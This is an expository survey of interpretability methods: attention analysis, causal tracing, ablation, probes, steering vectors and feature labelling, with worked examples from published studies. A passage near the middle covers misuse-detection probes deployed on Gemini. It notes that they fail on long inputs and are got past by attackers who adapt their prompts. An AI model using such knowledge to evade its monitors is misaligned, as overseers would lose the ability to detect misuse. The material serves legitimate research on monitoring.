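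Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when they deleted each word. On film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same ranking. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because an LSTM's vector for one word can contain information about all the others. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, though Jain and Wallace don't treat either as the truth about importance.

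Next they kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the attention map highlighted "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted score by a median of 0.006, and a deliberate search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same score. For many texts in every dataset, the search found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). If every word's vector reflects the tone of the whole review, the weighted average of the vectors will be much the same whichever words get the most weight. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights changed those predictions, probably because a few words are enough to indicate diabetes.

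Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but objected to their search for other attention weights that give the same output. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched separately for each text. A typical review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same output. Nobody had shown that a trained network would use any of these alternative sets.

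Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention. They trained networks with equal attention weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets from the argument. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the original network from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, its attention varied a good deal between runs, which makes the alternative weights found there less surprising.

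They then trained entire networks to imitate the original's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's. This worked, although the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews an imitator scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. To find out whether its weights were as good an explanation, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. In this test they used an imitator trained to differ more strongly:

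| Weights given to the simple model | F1 on film reviews | F1 on diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the imitator | 0.700 | 0.503 |

Trained attention evidently picks out words that are informative about the task. This doesn't show that the original network relied on those words, because the simple model is a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the imitators should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from an attention map. But how freely the weights can be changed may depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the imitation method to question answering and sentence inference, where it failed to produce different weights.

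### Attention maps in recent work

Some recent work on language models treats attention weights as a record of where information is routed and looks elsewhere for evidence that the model uses it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a word that the model would otherwise very probably have used. The forbidden word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over heads could hide one decisive head, but the average map doesn't show which instructions will fail.

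High attention weights are not a reliable sign that a head is important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes 2019 ablation experiments in which heads that put high weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) tests explanations of attention heads by replacing the heads with programs and measuring how well the model performs. In GPT-2 and TinyLlama, deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them, until roughly half of the heads in one model and a third in the other were replaced. A successful replacement is therefore evidence for the program only if deleting the head would have hurt performance.

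An attention map shows only which positions a head draws on and in what proportions. To test whether information about "Paris" reaches the answer through a head, an experimenter can replace only the vector that the head takes from the "Paris" position with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Rome. If the answer shifts towards Rome, the head carries information about the city from that position, and later parts of the network use it.

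### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing begins with an intervention of this kind. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In a third run they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, at one layer and one position, and let the network compute everything after it as usual. The colour of that cell in the map is the recovery, which they call the indirect effect:

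IE = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Adding noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the drop. A second bright area appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the network computes its answer from the activations there.

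To map MLP and attention blocks separately, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring the output of a single MLP block had almost no effect. They plotted each result at the middle layer, so a bright cell represents ten layers. The average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks at the subject's last token, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks at the same token. Individual prompts can differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive position was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

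"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also reports an experiment that froze the MLP outputs at the subject's position at their noisy values. Restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer, while restoring it in higher layers still did. Freezing the attention blocks had no such effect. This is good evidence that middle MLP blocks help recall the fact.

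Meng and colleagues also proposed that those blocks store the fact. This is a claim about weights, but tracing changes only activations, so they tested it with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP block. They could use it to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, even in reworded prompts, while mostly leaving other facts unchanged.

### The choice of corruption

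A tracing map also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the input. When Meng and colleagues used noise a third as strong, it barely affected the answer, leaving too little recovery to measure. Two other kinds of noise gave smaller but still usable effects. Also corrupting the token after the subject weakened the map but did not move its main bright spot.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares noise with token replacement. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Colosseum" gives an ordinary prompt with its own answer, so the experimenter can measure the logit of "Seattle" relative to that of "Rome".

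The two corruptions can produce maps with different bright cells. Suppose an activation carries only the information that the subject is a landmark. Noise destroys that information, so restoring the activation may make every city more likely, including Seattle. The Colosseum prompt already contains that information, so restoring the same activation has no effect. A cell that is bright under both corruptions is better evidence that the activation identifies this particular landmark. Noise also has the usual drawback of giving the network values it never normally receives.

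### Editing away from the bright spot

If a causal tracing map shows where a network stores a fact, that location should be the best place to edit the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They traced each fact and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

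The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts appeared to lie in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, although editing within that range works well. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

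Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME averaged above 96 percent success at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the failure at the last layer probably accounts for much of what the choice of layer explained. But Hase and colleagues also tried other measures of success, three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the situation that tracing itself creates.

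The result removes much of the support that ROME gave to the storage claim, because an edit that works almost anywhere can't show where the fact was stored before the edit. Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where activations carry information about the fact, which is a different question from where to change the weights. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP block could hold any fact equally well, so their broader picture partly survives. But Hase and colleagues point out that swapping a transformer's layers can badly damage the model, so layers are not simply interchangeable.

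Researchers have continued to use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traces facts in a two-layer toy transformer and finds higher scores for the first MLP block, so it edits that block. Given Hase and colleagues' results, trying the edit in both layers would be a better guide to where to edit. To support a claim that the traced block stores a fact, an experimenter would need to show, in addition to a successful edit, that removing the fact from that block makes the model lose it, even in reworded prompts, and that equally large changes to other blocks do not.

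### Self-repair

Some maps show the opposite experiment, in which the researcher ablates each part of a working network and colours it by how much the output falls. These maps can miss important parts because later parts of the network may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the answer's logit, with its total effect, which is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although without this compensation it ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation may also break later parts.

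After McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

In an invented example with the same rate of repair, attention layers A, B and C raise the logit of the right answer, and a late MLP block M lowers it. B and M both respond to A.

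| Contribution to the logit | Intact | A ablated | C ablated | A and B ablated | A ablated, B and M frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| M | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Fall in the logit | – | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The ablation map gives A a score of 0.9 and C a score of 1.2, so C looks more important although A contributes two and a half times as much. A's low score correctly reflects that the network can do fairly well without A, but it understates how much of the answer comes from A in normal operation. Freezing B and M at their original values reveals A's full contribution of 3.0, and ablating A and B together shows that B compensates when A alone is removed.

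A similar case occurs in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help to choose the right name in sentences about two people. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because backup heads compensate. The paper proposes measuring every other head's ablation effect with the three heads present and with them removed, and looking for effects that grow. It also proves that measurements of individual parts in the intact network can't always distinguish an inactive backup from a part that does nothing.

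Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the picture of a backup that switches on. They weakened the signal from one or two key neurons by degrees while four language models judged statements true or false. A switch would stay at its resting value until the signal fell below some level, but most of the later units they examined changed in a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

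Here E is the unit's contribution to the verdict, and λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about true or false) to −1 (the opposite answer). A negative γ means that the unit always counteracts the signal, so removing the signal also removes that counteracting effect. Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Block M in the table would fit their account, since it already had an effect before anyone ablated A.

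Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. Because some of what a layer writes is removed one layer later, direct effects can overstate a part's importance, just as ablation can understate it. Maps of direct effects and maps of ablation effects are more informative together than alone.

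*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in a vision model depended on the content an ablation removed, not on the size of the disturbance. To test whether compensation is a general reaction to any disturbance of the same size, it used disturbances that matched the ablation in size and position but were unrelated to what the block computed.

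## Probes and steering directions

Tracing and ablation maps show which parts of a network matter to its output. Probes and steering vectors are supposed to show what an activation represents, and both treat a concept as a direction in activation space. A probe measures how far an activation lies along that direction, which suggests that the network stores a variable there and computes with it. A steering vector moves the activation along the direction, which suggests that the network controls its own behavior by making the same kind of change.

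### How a linear probe works

A linear probe for sentiment, like the one on film reviews described earlier, takes the activation vector h from each labelled review and computes

p(positive | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each number in h by a matching weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, while the network's weights stay fixed. The vector w gives the direction of the line. A property with more than two values, such as part of speech, needs one score per value. The researcher reports how often the probe is right on new reviews, or its AUROC (0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking).

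A probe can have a perfect score on something the network ignores. Suppose the activation at some layer has only two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if the review is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The second, h₂, is 1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative. The rest of the network computes

rating = 3h₂

A probe with w = (1, 0) always classifies tense correctly, but changing h₁ from 1 to −1 doesn't change any rating because no later step uses h₁. A probe with w = (0, 1) always classifies sentiment correctly, and flipping the sign of h₂ changes the rating from 3 to −3. Because the probes are equally accurate, only the interventions show that the network uses sentiment, but not tense, to compute the rating.

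### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the structure of the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the set of part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

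| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gains only 0.1 points on the real tags and can memorise almost any labelling, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate, at 96.6 percent, but more selective, at 31.4.

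A probe's selectivity also depends on the activations it is trained on. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. If a layer clearly preserves each word's identity, the same probe can memorise the random labels more easily, so it looks less selective.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of about 0.28 in Llama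 3.1 8B and about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the activations contain more than position. It doesn't show that the model uses the extra information, because the tense probe in the two-number network would also pass a control task, and that network makes no use of tense.

### Encoded but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created a similar situation in trained networks. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used only sentence pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help to choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many ordinary pairs. For one type of LSTM-based network, a probe recovered tense with 82.8 percent accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9 percent after the ordinary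 training, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, and a probe could tell well above chance which ones contained it, even though the task didn't require this information. Networks with larger internal vectors retained more of it.

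These results show that a network may encode a property that is irrelevant to its task. They don't show how common this is in large language models, which learn to predict all kinds of text. Tense, for example, is irrelevant to the restricted task but helps predict the next word in many sentences.

### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing that property from its activations should make it perform worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT, a transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which involves training a linear probe, deleting the directions it used, and repeating with a new probe until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control,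 they deleted the same number of random directions.

BERT's accuracy was about 94 percent before any deletion, because in this experiment it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deleting the property (%) | Word accuracy after deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
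| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but deleting them did little or no harm. Even when BERT had to predict hidden words, its accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point. Elazar and colleagues intervened on the last layer, and they suggest that earlier layers may have already used this information. Part of speech is a convincing case of a property that BERT uses in the last layer, because deleting it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with only 4 for the random control.

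Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence for this is much weaker. To delete information about these relations, they removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30. This lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it by 82. When the words were hidden from BERT, both kinds of deletion gave the same accuracy, 4.67 percent.

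Many studies delete only one direction, which can leave the same information elsewhere in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that contains sentiment twice, h = (y, y). If the probe relies on the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read sentiment perfectly from the second copy. The deletion disrupts the network if later layers use the first copy and has no effect if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs sentiment, because the activation still contains it.

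Jiang found the same pattern in networks trained on simple tasks, such as keeping track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. On that task, deleting one direction from Mamba, a pretrained network, lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 percent, but deleting the full set of directions found by INLP removed almost all of its performance. In the two pretrained models that Jiang highlights, deleting the full set lowered accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while deleting random sets of the same size lowered it by less than 3 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 0.02 percent drop that the single direction is irrelevant. Training a new probe after the deletion is an easy way to catch this mistake, but it must be the right kind of probe, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find.

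### Completeness and selectivity

An experimenter can also change a property's value instead of deleting it. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". To test whether BERT uses the subject's grammatical number, an experimenter can try to change it from singular to plural inside the network without changing that of "keys".

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such changes work, using separate probes trained on other sentences. Completeness is how close the new activation comes to the intended value. If the separate probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the change, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity here has a different meaning from the one in control tasks. It measures how little the intervention affects other properties, in this case the number of "keys", and is 1 if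 nothing else changes. Reliability combines completeness C and selectivity S:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of a series of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
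| FGSM | Changes the activation to flip a non-linear probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes directions used by linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes a small set of directions chosen to defeat any linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Increasing a method's strength makes the change more complete, but beyond a certain point it also does more damage to the other property. This makes the network's later behavior hard to interpret. If the output stays the same at a completeness of 0.33, that may only mean the subject's number is still there. A changed output may be due to damage to the representation of "keys", since selectivity is 0.40.

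FGSM and similar non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The deletion methods may be somewhat better than their low scores suggest. English has no nouns without grammatical number, so deletion produces activations unlike any that the separate probes were trained on, and Canby and colleagues think this may explain the scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, and its new method achieves perfect completeness on many of the tests.

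Even perfect completeness shows only that another probe outputs the intended value. Later layers might use a different copy of the property, as in Jiang's example. Reassuringly, Canby and colleagues found that more reliable interventions generally had more effect on BERT's choice of verb.

### What steering shows

Steering is simpler. The experimenter adds a vector v, scaled by a number λ, to an activation:

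h′ = h + λv

Researchers often compute a steering direction v by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, such as the same question followed by an honest and a dishonest answer, and averaging the differences between their activations. If adding v makes honest answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely, then changing the activations along v has a causal effect on the output, at that layer and on those prompts. As Joshi and colleagues argue about refusal, this doesn't show that v is the variable the network normally uses.

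Suppose the film-review network has a third number, h₃, which is 0 for every real review, and that the rating is now 3h₂ + 3h₃. All three of these vectors raise the rating by exactly 3λ:

- (0, 1, 0), which changes sentiment
- (0, 0, 1), which changes a number that never varies in normal use
- (1, 1, 0), which changes tense as much as sentiment

Averaging differences between real reviews can't produce the vector (0, 0, 1), because h₃ is the same for all of them. But it produces twice the vector (1, 1, 0) if all the positive reviews in the sample are in the past tense and all the negative ones are in the present. A researcher can guard against this by matching the reviews for tense and checking what else the vector changes. Patching a subspace of activations has a weakness similar to that of steering along h₃.

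Average effects can also hide what happens on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each prompt had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The researchers measured that answer's logit minus the other's for values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works as intended.

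The slopes varied widely between prompts for every behaviour. For several behaviours, almost half of the prompts had negative slopes, meaning that adding the vector made the behaviour less likely on those prompts. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the prompts used to make the vectors were balanced in these respects. A vector that is supposed to represent a personality trait may therefore partly represent the label of the answer. The vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the instructions, though less well on average. Readers would learn much more from a graph of the slopes for individual prompts than from the average slope.

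### Concepts that form a circle

Even a successful steering vector assumes that one direction is enough for a concept. Days of the week are a counterexample. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, Tuesday day 1 and so on, the position of day α is

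(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A probe that reads only the horizontal axis can't tell Tuesday from Sunday. Steering also fails, because no single fixed vector moves every day to the next one. The vector that moves Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is far outside the circle and in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday.

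Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer's activation from a prompt containing the replacement day. GPT-2 also had the circle but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so the circle alone isn't enough to do the task.

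*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does this task by addition rather than by rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from the August question to an addition problem, made it answer 14. The circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has worked out the sum in layer 18. This doesn't contradict the earlier intervention, which changed the starting day, because the circle can supply that day to the calculation without being rotated.

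Representing weekdays as a circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported a close match between distances along such curves and changes in a model's output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed smoothly when they did this near the output, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, but at layer 2 it changed in jumps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days.

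Gupta and colleagues also tested what the points between days on the circle might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that the activation for "very early on Tuesday" shifted slightly towards Monday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between days, and irrelevant words like "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large shift in another direction changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle, not along its edge.

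The weekday circle is therefore better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

### Probes used only for prediction

A probe used as an alarm needs no causal interpretation. For example, a probe can reliably detect requests for help with cyberattacks even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads. The main risk is that the probe will fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

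*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect misuse requests. Work from 2025 had already suggested that probes could detect misuse with little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. The best Gemini probes classified requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when prompted, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent, to a language model reduced errors further. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

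Probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a few suspicious tokens may barely affect the average in a long document. For example, if one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 for 20 tokens but only 0.005 for 2,000. Kramár and colleagues improved performance by using the highest scores instead of an average. They still needed varied training data, and their changes did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to get past the probe.

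In 2026, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tested probes trained on one set of maths problems, MATH, on another set, GSM8K, within the same model. A standard probe had an AUROC of only 0.630 on the new problems. A probe that described each activation by its relation to reference examples reached 0.753, but the same approach gave no average improvement in detecting unsafe content.

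*Legible Failures* reports that probes detected when a model had mixed up which items in a prompt belonged together, and did so better than the model's own confidence. The probes kept this advantage in all six models tested when the prompts had new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of interference. When two of these changed at once, the advantage remained in five of the six. Anyone who relies on such a probe should therefore test it on the kinds of input it will receive in use, including combinations of changes and deliberate attempts to evade it.

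## Feature labels

A probe starts with a concept and looks for a direction in the activations. Labelling works the other way round: a researcher starts with a neuron or a feature and looks for a concept that describes it. The result is a phrase such as "legal language", which readers tend to take as three claims at once:

- Coverage: the unit is active whenever the text contains legal language.
- Exclusivity: the unit is active only on legal language.
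- Use: later parts of the network treat the unit's activity as a sign of legal language.

Any of these can be true without the others. A unit that is active on every contract but also on every recipe has coverage without exclusivity, and the reverse is true of a unit that is active only on the word "plaintiff". A unit with both might still have no effect on the output, like the number for tense in the film-review network. Automated labelling partly tests coverage and exclusivity but does not test use.

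### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers first tried to label neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents them as overlapping directions in its activation space. If that is right, the units worth labelling are directions, which researchers must find before they can label them.

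A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps of arithmetic, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values f, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the values to zero and allows no negative ones. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its value, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

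loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the error in the approximation. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, often the sum of their values, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. (Some versions add a further term, for example to revive features that are never active.)

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how blue a shape is and one for how square, and a blue square gives x = (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions "blue" (1, 0) and "square" (0, 1) reproduces x exactly with the values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary that also has the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reproduce x exactly using only that feature, with a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a "blue square" feature, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately. The loss depends only on the size of the error and the penalty, not on what a feature means or what later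 layers do with it.

### Writing and scoring a label

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model write the labels. They run the network on a large body of text, collect passages that activate a feature, and prompt the language model for a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token of some passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023 and used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

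Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so later work often uses one of two scores that need less. In "detection", the language model must pick out the passages on which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with certain tokens marked and must determine whether those tokens activate the feature. All of these scores measure how well a label predicts activity. Joshi and colleagues place automated labels on the first level of the causal ladder because predicting when a feature is active doesn't confirm that it has any causal role.

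The choice of passages can bias both the label and its score. For example, a neuron might have activations between 8 and 10 on legal texts, which make up 1 percent of a collection, and between 3 and 5 on recipes, which make up 4 percent. The twenty strongest examples would all be legal texts, so a language model given only those would write the label "legal language", although four out of five texts that activate the neuron are recipes. If the label is then scored on the five strongest texts and five random ones, there is an 82 percent chance that the random texts include no recipes, in which case the label can score very well.

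The same kind of test can miss that a label is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest examples all contain "2000". If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.05 percent. The label will therefore almost certainly get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about "2001".

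### One neuron, several meanings

A label can also depend on which collection of texts was used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a convincing label.

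Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was random or contained the sentences that scored highest for a neuron or direction.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
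| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody had reason to think those directions represented anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction tend to be close to one another and share a theme. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. The annotators' readiness to see patterns probably contributed too.

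Some directions did have a stable meaning. In 1.6 percent of the tested pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. A trend over the whole range of activations is better evidence than the top ten sentences. Varied text also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two parts of a mixed collection, though it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

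### Testing the claims separately

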